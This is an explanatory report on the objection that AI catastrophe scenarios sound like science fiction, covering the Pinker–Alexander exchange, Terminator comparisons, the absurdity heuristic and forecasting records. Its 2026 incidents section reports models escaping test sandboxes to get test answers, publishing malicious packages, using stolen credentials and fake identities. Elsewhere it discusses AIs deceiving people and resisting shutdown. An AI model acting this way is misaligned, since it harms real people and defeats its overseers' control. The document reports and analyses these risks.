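# "Sounds like science fiction": an objection to AI-risk scenarios and the replies to it

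## The objection and the resemblance it starts from

An AI catastrophe scenario is an account of how advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Some people who build AI take such scenarios seriously. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Many people reply that these scenarios sound like science fiction, by which they mean that they are unlikely to happen. This report calls that reply the fiction objection.

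The objection that AI-risk scenarios sound like science fiction is at least about ten years old. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a layman's introduction from 2016, lists it as item 1.1, right after defining a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human. Experts raise it as readily as newcomers do. Carlini (2025) reports in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that many "entirely reasonable researchers" hear the argument for doom as dystopian science fiction and then dismiss nearer dangers too, including some that sound nothing like fiction to Carlini. Wennerberg met the same reaction at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, where the audience laughed at the question of why campaigners against data centers have so little to do with campaigners against extinction.

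### Pinker, Marcus and the charge of absurdity

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, pressed the objection in autumn 2026 in an exchange with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes *Astral Codex Ten*. On September 20 Alexander complained that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous, and challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and stood by "preposterous" for most of the scenarios. His leading example was the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses human bodies as raw material. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he would have liked to read Pinker's words to him on stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence.

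Pinker used that phrase as the heading for the first part of his next essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which the magazine *Quillette* published on November 23, 2026. There he quotes the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander coauthored, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker adds that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, which makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. In these opening paragraphs, Pinker relies on readers to find the story ridiculous and gives no reason for thinking it false.

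Alexander's letter reviews Pinker's record on AI, which bears on how far to trust that reaction. According to Alexander, at each stage from GPT-2 in 2019 onward, Pinker found it implausible that language models would get much smarter. In 2022 both took part in a dispute over sums that GPT-3 got wrong, such as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do those sums, and an OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The record suggests that Pinker's sense of the implausible has been a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on what a very capable AI would aim at and whether people could stop it.

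Pinker also makes arguments that don't depend on whether AI catastrophe scenarios sound like science fiction. He holds that intelligence is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that even a brilliant intelligence can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In 2023, in remarks reproduced in the LessWrong post *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI*, he compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which people can imagine but not build. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, picks out two more points from the November essay: AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, and numerical odds of extinction are "moods with decimal points." An interview published a few days later in Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, discusses whether greater intelligence brings a desire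 for power. If Pinker is right about how intelligence works or about AI's dependence on people, the case for the catastrophe scenarios is much weaker.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, had made a similar mixture of arguments on September 10. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had just told the news anchor Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) objected to a "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies." He also gave *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the backhanded compliment of being "entertaining science fiction," but praised it as a call to take the risks seriously.

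Marcus's main complaint, more specific than absurdity, is that he has never seen anyone from the worried camp explain carefully how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting people gone to killing every last one. He thinks they underestimate human resourcefulness and know nothing about how wars work. He also argues that talk of doom has made the AI companies richer, because investors take it as proof of the technology's power. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the scenarios are true. Marcus does worry about AI, and in October he said that it would cause deaths and that the industry could not be left to regulate itself, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

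### The case for concern in two premises

The pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022), in the post *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, condenses the view that Pinker and Marcus are attacking into two premises: people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their aims. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its makers did not intend and people do not share.

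Neither premise involves malice, and strange aims can lead to harm without it. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained why in a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). A con man who wants only money will lie to get it, even if he takes no pleasure in lying. Similarly, very different final aims make the same intermediate steps useful, including gathering resources, deceiving people who might interfere and staying switched on. Yudkowsky calls this instrumental convergence. His favorite illustration is an AI whose only task is to put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate. An AI clever enough to invent the biotechnology for that could also work out that it is more likely to succeed if nobody can shut it down.

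The two premises support concern, but they do not establish a probability, and they leave a gap that Marcus has pointed out. He grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but doubts that they are trying to take over now or will be soon. Even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, he wants to know how everyone would die. A reader could accept the two premises, take the danger seriously and still think total extinction very unlikely.

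### Three inferences in one phrase

"Sounds like science fiction" is a compressed argument, and people unpack it in different ways.

Some people who say that an AI-risk scenario sounds like science fiction mean that it is strange, and that strange things are unlikely. This is a claim about prior probability, the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence. For example, a doctor who has not yet looked at a scan can still estimate the chance of a tumor from how common such tumors are. Someone who laughs at the idea of extinction by AI before hearing the case for it has, in effect, given it a very low prior probability. Pinker does the same when he calls the idea "preposterous", at least where he gives no argument for the word.

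Others mean that a claim this large needs very strong evidence. A person can hold this view without finding the scenario strange. The death of everyone on Earth would be the largest event in history, and it seems reasonable to ask for more than a plausible sketch before believing in it. Marcus's demand for a detailed account of how the killing would happen is close to this view.

Some critics also infer from the resemblance that the scenario probably came from stories. If a person believes in killer AI because of a film, the belief gives nobody else a reason to share it. The cryptographer Matthew Green made this point jokingly when he described part of the AI safety community as "people who saw Terminator too many times," a remark Drezner quotes in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. In another version of the argument, the story comes from AI companies' marketing.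 Marx calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products, and the science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), likewise treats it as a story that the industry has imposed.

These inferences can fail separately, so each needs its own test. Examples of strange things that came true would weaken the argument from strangeness, but they would not supply the strong evidence that a huge claim requires. Proof that the worry began in technical argument, with no influence from films, would not show that a catastrophe is likely either. All the inferences start from the premise that AI catastrophe scenarios resemble science fiction, which some of the people most worried about AI deny.

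### What *The Terminator* gets right

The film *The Terminator* (1984) comes up most, along with its sequel *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). An American military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. Survivors form a resistance, and Skynet sends an android back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born.

Both films explain why Skynet attacks humanity. In the first, a soldier from the future recounts that the defense computers "got smart," saw all people as a threat and decided on extermination in a microsecond. In the sequel, the military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defense, and it learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware within weeks. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fires its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. In both accounts, Skynet treats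 people as a threat because they can switch it off, as in Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, and not because it hates them.

The rest of the plot has little to do with the concern. People worried about AI don't expect time travel. The robot soldiers, who take up most of the screen time, suggest that the danger comes from armed robots, while the worry is about what a superior intelligence could do by any means. The war is also a roughly fair fight. As skluug remarks, Skynet never does anything especially clever, such as inventing technology far better than anything people have, presumably because the film would then have no story.

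### The quarrel over the comparison

People who work on AI risk have mostly distanced themselves from *The Terminator*. Press coverage of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons, featured the Terminator so often that Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* calls the character the institute's persistent foe. When the journalist Matthew Yglesias asked about *Terminator 2* on a podcast in March 2021, fellow journalist Kelsey Piper answered that AI risk does not look much like it. She said that films in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged serious work on the subject, and she thought the cigarette company Philip Morris was a better comparison. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Harris called the Hollywood version "a cartoon fear," and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody sensible expects computer chips to spontaneously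 develop a wish to do harm.

This is a fair description of sinister robots in general but not of Skynet, which is the best point in skluug's post. The films give Skynet the same kind of motive that Yudkowsky gives his hypothetical AI. skluug suspects that people are thinking of *The Matrix*, whose AI villain compares humanity to a plague. Dylan Matthews of Vox wrote an article on why AI disaster would not resemble *The Terminator*, and by skluug's account he got the plot wrong, saying that people had built Skynet in order to slaughter people. Matthews contrasted the film with a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, and he took influence to mean persuasion. But Christiano has said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant, which makes his scenario rather like the film.

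Piper's alternative, the tobacco company, is no better as a comparison for this risk. It is a good model of a business that profits from harm it understands. But people worry that misaligned AI would resist attempts to withdraw it, which cigarettes do not do.

A stronger reason to reject the comparison is that the films may teach viewers the wrong response. skluug's *Followup on Terminator* quotes a reader called Gavin, who objects that the films spend about ten minutes on the alignment problem and then three hours on people beating robots in physical fights. A viewer could conclude that the remedy is to avoid building armed androids, or that humanity would win. Gavin thinks that if an AI suddenly gained a large lead in intelligence, there would be no war to fight. skluug accepted this as the most glaring hole in the original post, which had already conceded that real AI risk might be "worse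 than Terminator" when it came to the fight. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, on their book's website, where they advise against anchoring on any fictional AI because the real thing probably won't be much like it.

In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), Yglesias sided with skluug but accepted the comparison only for Skynet and not for the androids, which addresses much of Gavin's complaint. He suggests that a researcher who is asked at a party whether AI safety is about the Terminator should say yes, basically, and then explain that the worry is the off-screen part where a defense system decides that humanity is the threat. He also likes the third film, in which wrecking one research program only delays Skynet, since rival militaries would keep any such program going. He notes that AI researchers who see no danger dislike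 the films, and takes this as good evidence that people who are worried should embrace them. This argument is poor, because the researchers might dislike the films for misleading people, and worried people would then have the same reason to avoid them.

skluug argues that denying the resemblance to *The Terminator* confuses listeners. A speaker says the risk is not like the film, then describes machines exterminating humanity, and the audience wonders whether it has misunderstood or the speaker is being evasive. This is plausible, but the evidence on either side consists of anecdotes and guesses. Aryeh Englander, who had pitched AI risk to many people, reported that the comparison rarely made the idea seem less plausible to them and often made it feel more real. He had repeated the usual complaints about Skynet for years before he watched *Terminator 2* and found it closer to the real concern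 than he had been told. Another reader, Mauricio, thought that engineers and policy staff would react badly to anything that sounded silly, and that busy people decide in seconds whether an idea is worth hearing. A third reader proposed testing the messages on focus groups. skluug withdrew the charge that rejecting the comparison is "fundamentally dishonest," granting that what counts as "like" is highly subjective.

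Mauricio also worried that people who hear the comparison will assume the speaker got the idea from a film. This is the inference about origins again. Denying the resemblance is a weak defense against it, because the listener has seen the film too and can recognize a machine that turns on the people trying to switch it off.

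## When strangeness counts as evidence

A person who laughs at an AI catastrophe scenario is applying the rule of thumb that what seems absurd is probably false, which works nearly all the time. Yudkowsky called this the absurdity heuristic in a 2007 essay, which Alexander quotes at length in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. People need a rule like this because nobody has time to investigate every report of an egg unscrambling itself. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Absurdity heuristic* recommends it as a way to keep out nonsense.

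Yudkowsky objects to absurdity bias, the error of rejecting claims because they sound absurd when that rule is unreliable or better information should override it. For example, most objects fall, so a rising one looks absurd, but someone who knows the underlying laws and can calculate how a helium balloon will behave should trust the calculation. Yudkowsky also cites the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913 for selling stock on the "absurd" promise that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic.

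People also ignore abstract evidence because they find its conclusion absurd. Yudkowsky's example is research suggesting that extra spending on medicine does not improve health. Many people reject this research because it seems obvious to them that medicine cures. The oddness of the result is a poor reason to doubt the studies, though there may be good ones.

The heuristic also fails when surface regularities do not last over the period in question. Yudkowsky thinks this is normal for forecasts fifty years out. For example, "machines do not hold conversations" was a reliable rule for most of history but no longer holds.

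This last failure bears most directly on AI. Nobody can calculate what a future AI will do the way they can calculate a balloon's ascent, so appealing to known laws does little to support worries about AI. Instrumental convergence is an abstract argument that a listener might wrongly ignore, but people dispute how much it proves. The instability of surface impressions affects every long-range forecast about AI, including the comforting ones. It removes a reason for being sure that a catastrophe won't happen, without giving any reason to expect one.

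Yudkowsky qualified his own argument. He wrote that many 20th-century events would have seemed absurd in the 19th century, but that none broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. A reader replied that nuclear reactions do break the law as people understood it in 1850, and that physicists saved it by counting mass as a form of energy. The correction is fair, but deep laws have still held up far better than surface impressions. Known physics gives no grounds for dismissing a machine that outwits people, although it does give good grounds for dismissing Skynet's time machine.

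### Knowing when to trust the reaction

Alexander's essay begins with a reader's challenge to one of his earlier posts. The post made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and its main argument was that the plan was absurd. The reader asked how he could reconcile this argument with his belief in AI risk, which many people find equally absurd.

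His defense is that every argument rests somewhere on a judgment of absurdity. If he showed that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check that against their existing projects, but only by assuming that they have no secret construction technology. He suggests that a writer can stop at the first level where the audience agrees, but should not do so when the audience is divided. As a young man he looked for rebuttals of a book on extrasensory perception and found only skeptics calling its believers morons, which did not help him find out whether the book was right. By this standard, Pinker's opening pages on *AI 2027* suit only readers who already agree with him.

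Alexander offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer for someone thinking alone. One is to make predictions and keep score. If things you rate at 1% happen a third of the time, you are giving up on strange ideas too soon. Another is to reconsider when people you trust bring you facts. He also suggests occasionally investigating something you feel sure about in depth, in case it is false.

Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why an idea came up. A claim that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058 deserves no thought, because nothing singled that number out. Neom deserves some, because a government proposed to spend $500 billion on it, and a skeptic has to explain why. His own explanation is a megalomaniac king with frightened advisers. He concedes that this comes close to a habit he hates, explaining away people's beliefs instead of answering them. By the same test,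 AI catastrophe scenarios deserve some thought, because some of the people building the technology assert them. Critics who attribute the belief to marketing or films are offering the same kind of explanation that Alexander gives for Neom. The charge that worried people treat invented events in films as evidence needs separate examination.

### How far strangeness can move a probability

Alexander's advice leaves open how much weight the reaction should carry. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes that question precise. In its odds form it reads:

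**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Here the claim is that some scenario will happen, and the evidence is that the scenario sounds like science fiction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of false scenarios about technology decades ahead sound like science fiction, and 40% of true ones do. The likelihood ratio is then one half. Someone who gave an AI extinction scenario a 10% chance before considering how strange it sounds should move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 18, or about 5%. Strangeness counts against the scenario, but a 5% chance of human extinction is still high enough to worry about.

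People who call a scenario preposterous usually mean that its probability is far below 5%. Lowering a probability from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) takes a likelihood ratio of 1/111, which means true scenarios would have to be about 110 times less likely than false ones to sound like fiction. Even if every false scenario sounded like fiction, fewer than one true scenario in a hundred could. That may well hold for reports of what someone saw in the street yesterday, since almost all true reports of that kind are mundane, but it is very hard to believe about technology fifty years ahead.

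A person can also reach a tiny probability by counting the same strangeness twice. Suppose someone would have put a scenario at 18%, or odds of 2 to 9, if it had sounded ordinary. Because it sounds strange, she halves the odds, which gives her a prior probability of 10%. If she then halves the odds again because it sounds like science fiction, she gets 5%, even though she has learned nothing new. A critic may count the strangeness in the prior or as evidence, but not both. Much of the reply by Holden Karnofsky, former co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, addresses the harder question of where the prior should come from.

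### "Absurd" against "I don't know"

Yudkowsky also made the bolder claim that, over the last few centuries, dismissing predictions as absurd has done worse than saying "I don't know," because it ruled out what actually happened.

Commenters on the essay objected that its examples were all absurd-sounding things that came true. People in 1900 could have imagined many absurd futures, most of which never arrived. A fair test would take every prediction that people called absurd and count how many came true.

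How many would have to come true for Yudkowsky to be right? The logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, gives an answer. It penalizes a forecaster by the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Someone who always says 50% takes a penalty of 0.69 each time. Someone who says "absurd" and means 1% pays only 0.01 when the thing fails to happen, but 4.61 when it does. If a fraction *f* of the things she calls absurd come true, she breaks even with the 50% guesser when

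**4.61*f* + 0.01(1 − *f*) = 0.69**

which gives *f* of about 0.15. So "absurd" loses to "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of the things people call absurd come true. A more emphatic skeptic has less room for error. If "absurd" means one in a thousand, the break-even point drops to 10%, and if it means one in a million, to 5%.

Yudkowsky's essay does not show that the real figure is near 15%, so his claim is unproven. The claim also depends on what "I don't know" means. 50% is a natural reading for a yes-or-no question, but if a detailed scenario is one of hundreds of possible futures, spreading belief evenly would give it less than 1%, about what the skeptic said.

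Beating a coin flip is a low standard. If 10% of the things someone calls absurd come true, an estimate of 1% is more accurate than 50%, but 10% is more accurate than either. One commenter noted that "absurd" can mean either that something looks implausible on the surface or that its probability is minute, and mixing up the two makes it easy to set the probability too low. Surface implausibility may justify lowering a probability somewhat, but it cannot by itself justify concluding that the probability is minute.

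### What track records show

No one seems to have run the fair test on predictions that people called absurd. The nearest substitute is the record of people who made bold predictions. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports a study he commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, because they thought a lot about future technology but were famous for entertaining stories rather than accurate forecasts.

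Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and left out their fiction. Its scorers marked each prediction as right or wrong, or put it in a third group for ambiguous cases and near misses. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky's figures cover predictions at least 30 years ahead, and the percentages leave out the third group.

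| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 right, 29 wrong (44%) | 129 right, 148 wrong (47%) | 19 right, 41 wrong (32%) |
| Technology only | 11 right, 4 wrong (73%) | 85 right, 82 wrong (51%) | 14 right, 20 wrong (41%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 right, 11 wrong (48%) | 14 right, 10 wrong (58%) | 1 right, 16 wrong (6%) |
| Difficult, technology only, definite date | 5 right, 1 wrong (83%) | 6 right, 5 wrong (55%) | 0 right, 1 wrong (0%) |

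In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two in the air. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein unserious. He called the group's record mediocre but far from hopeless. He argued that much more work has gone into recent forecasts about AI, and that they deserve serious attention even if they are only as good as Asimov's.

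The difficult predictions are the most relevant to the absurdity heuristic. Together the three writers got 25 right and 37 wrong, a success rate of 40%, or 34% if the 12 ambiguous cases and near misses count as wrong. A skeptic who gave each prediction a 1% chance would have done much worse than a coin flipper, though on Heinlein's predictions alone the skeptic would have won easily. But a difficult prediction is not necessarily an absurd one, and the scorers were judging decades later how surprising each prediction would have been, which is hard to do once you know what happened.

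A software engineer's review from the same year reached a much bleaker conclusion. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly as written. Ray Kurzweil, known for forecasting exponential technological progress, got 4 of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and the best of those with enough concrete predictions to grade got 10%. All of these scores are below the 15% break-even point, and Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull ones, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants.

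The reviewer also thought that Karnofsky had overstated the accuracy of the three science-fiction writers. Many of the predictions in Arb's data are vague, and the scorers marked as correct one passage that contains only questions about computers in sports. But he granted that under stricter scoring the writers would still do much better than his futurists. He attributed good forecasting to detailed knowledge of the subject, and he doubted that attaching probabilities to a weak model improves it. That seems right, so a forecaster's knowledge of the subject is a better test of a forecast than how outlandish it sounds.

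Newer evidence suggests that people's sense of what is plausible can lead them to expect either too much or too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Specialists were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. The typical superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

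*What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, did better. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* scores it on Arb's scales and calls its predictions "generally very impressive." The evaluator spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. This is also a single forecast, and the evaluator may have chosen it because it already looked good.

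### The strange events of 2026

A machine escaping from the laboratory is a stock science fiction plot. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models were trying to get the solution to the test they were taking.

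The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that had to find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, on a simulated network. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, set out to publish a malicious software package. It needed an account to do this, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, so it tried to get money to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure.

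Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the model kept stating that everything was simulated. In September, Anthropic took a harsher view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which adds a fourth case. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Another model stopped its attack once it realized its target was real.

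The September assessment found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. A separate case, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), looks worse. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, and in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond their intended scope and affected real people and organizations. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the model created fake identities to submit malicious code on the software site GitHub.

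These events are further evidence that true accounts of advanced AI often sound like fiction. That moves the absurdity heuristic's likelihood ratio closer to one, so strangeness alone is an even weaker reason to dismiss a scenario. The commenters' warning about selection applies here too, since nobody is counting the strange AI stories that failed to come true this year.

In one incident, Mythos 5 was trying to get a flag and ended up looking for money, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But once companies tested capable models with safeguards off and internet access on, incidents like these would probably occur whether or not the world was headed for catastrophe. Because they are nearly as likely in either case, they should not change anyone's estimate of the risk much. The incidents were also rare. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, it found no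 further cases as severe as the four.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Working only from Anthropic's internal report, they thought the company was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and that reason will become less reassuring as the models improve.

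## Karnofsky's reply in the Most Important Century series

People who demand extraordinary evidence for AI catastrophe scenarios still have to say how much would be enough, which depends on the prior probability. Karnofsky tried to work out that probability in 2021 in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that this century could be the most important one humanity will ever have, because people may develop transformative AI in it. By this he means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and he has in mind AI that could do essentially all the human work that advances science and technology.

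When he wrote the series, Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, whose staff wrote many of the reports that the series summarizes. He joined Anthropic in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July, his wife is a cofounder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. That is a reason to check his arguments closely, which is easier because he puts numbers on them. He writes that the "wildness" of claims like his own was probably the biggest single reason he doubted them for many years.

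### Three wild views of the future

Karnofsky opened the series in July 2021 with *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will set off an explosion in productivity by 2100. Spacecraft could spread through the galaxy soon afterward, mining planets and building settlements that last for billions of years. People alive today would be living at the very start of the short period in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. He expects readers to find it far more likely that he has delusions of grandeur than that he is right.

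He compares this with a "conservative" view, in which people will settle the galaxy, but much later. Even if that takes 100,000 years, ten times as long as civilization has existed, the gap between that date and Karnofsky's is narrower than a pixel on a chart of the galaxy's history. Someone with the conservative view still has to believe that people today live at an astonishingly early and consequential moment.

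The "skeptical" view is that a civilization from Earth will never spread through the galaxy. Settling other planets may be impossible, people may decide against it, or humanity may destroy itself first. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined chance of more than 50%. But he finds it wild to be nearly certain of them, because that takes great confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over thousands of years. He adds that extinction by misaligned AI would not necessarily prove the skeptic right, since the AI could spread through the galaxy itself.

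Karnofsky thinks every view is wild because the situation itself is wild. Space travel looks feasible, yet the galaxy looks empty. He would find it unremarkable to live in a crowded galaxy, or in a world where nobody could hope to build a computer or leave the planet. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would move him a long way toward the skeptic's view, because whatever had stopped other species from expanding would probably stop people too.

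In another post, *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky says the future he pictures is far bigger, faster and weirder than the ones in science fiction films. If every serious view of the distant future sounds like science fiction, sounding like it cannot count against any particular view.

That argument gives much less support to claims about the next few decades. The conservative expects nothing extraordinary in the lifetime of anyone now living, and Karnofsky concedes that her view lacks the urgency of his own. AI catastrophe scenarios mostly concern this century, for which there are ordinary-sounding alternatives, so they need a separate defense.

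### How much evidence is enough

Karnofsky attempted that defense in August 2021 in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* He thinks that when a claim seems too wild, there is usually a simple, relevant way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, if a founder says her startup will be the next Google, a listener can point out that there may be millions of startups and almost none become Google. This gives a prior probability, and the founder then has to explain what makes her company different.

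The simple way to set a prior for a given century being the most important is to count centuries. Karnofsky has talked about civilization lasting for billions of years, or tens of millions of centuries. Only one of them can be the most important, so the prior is below 1 in 10,000,000.

His own estimate was 15–30%. He thought there was about a two-thirds chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. If it did, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable galaxy-wide civilization. Multiplying the first two probabilities gives about 33%, and multiplying all three gives about 17%, close to the two ends of his range.

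By Bayes' rule, raising a probability from 1 in 10,000,000 to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 million, and raising it to 30% takes about 4.3 million. It is hard to imagine an argument about future technology nearly that strong.

Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random draw, because the century that matters most is the one that launches a galaxy-wide civilization, and a launch ought to come early. Civilization began about 10,000 years ago, and people have already built computers and explored the solar system, so he thinks it reasonable to expect a launch within the next 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries. That gives each century a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Assuming only a 10% chance of a launch in the next 10,000 years gives the same figure. The likelihood ratio he needs then falls to between 180 and 430. Karnofsky says he is still short by a factor of about 100 and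 accepts that he has to make up the difference.

### Starting from AI instead

The burden of proof is far lighter if the claim is only that transformative AI will arrive this century, whether or not a later century matters more. Open Philanthropy's report on "semi-informative priors" estimates the chance while ignoring nearly everything about how AI works. Its estimate is meant to be one that a person could make if she had gone into isolation when the field began in 1956 and learned each year only how long people had been trying, how much they had invested and that they had not yet succeeded. If people had been failing for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. Failure over 65 years is much weaker evidence, especially when investment is growing so fast that the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made.

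The table compares these starting points with Karnofsky's 2021 estimates. The Open Philanthropy figures are for artificial general intelligence, and the chance of transformative AI could be somewhat higher.

| Claim | Starting probability | Karnofsky in 2021 | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important century, counting billions of years | below 1 in 10,000,000 | 15–30% | at least 1.8–4.3 million |
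| Most important century, counting the next 1,000 centuries | about 1 in 1,000 | 15–30% | about 180–430 |
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2060 | 13% | about 50% | about 7 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | about two-thirds | about 8 |

Even at 5% by 2100, the bottom of the report's range, the ratio needed is only about 38, which ordinary good evidence could plausibly supply. So a critic who demands extraordinary evidence for transformative AI this century is asking for too much, unless she can defend a much lower starting probability.

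The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, while transformative AI could mean growth of 100% a year or more. Karnofsky thinks this is a good reason to doubt very early dates for transformative AI. But he points out that growth accelerated over most of history, and that one model of the long-run trend projects an explosion between 2043 and 2065. The model fits the industrial revolution badly, though, and a reader pointed out that the growth rate has roughly halved since the 1960s. Karnofsky agreed that this mattered. He said he would give a growth explosion this century perhaps a 5–10% chance based on economic trends alone, and that the rest of his confidence came from evidence about AI.

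People have also overhyped AI before, which is another possible reason for doubt. According to a history of AI forecasts that Karnofsky cites, the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts expected human-level AI in the medium term. A second wave in the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. One long period of excessive optimism is a reason for some caution, but it isn't a long record of failed predictions. More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. Only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

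Karnofsky also distrusts very general reasons for dismissal, such as the fact that many people in the past have thought their own cause hugely important. He argues that somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and that a rule by which those people would reliably conclude otherwise is dangerous. But a rule that is wrong in one century out of a thousand is right in the other 999. His argument therefore works better as a warning about how harmful the error would be than as evidence that anyone is making it now.

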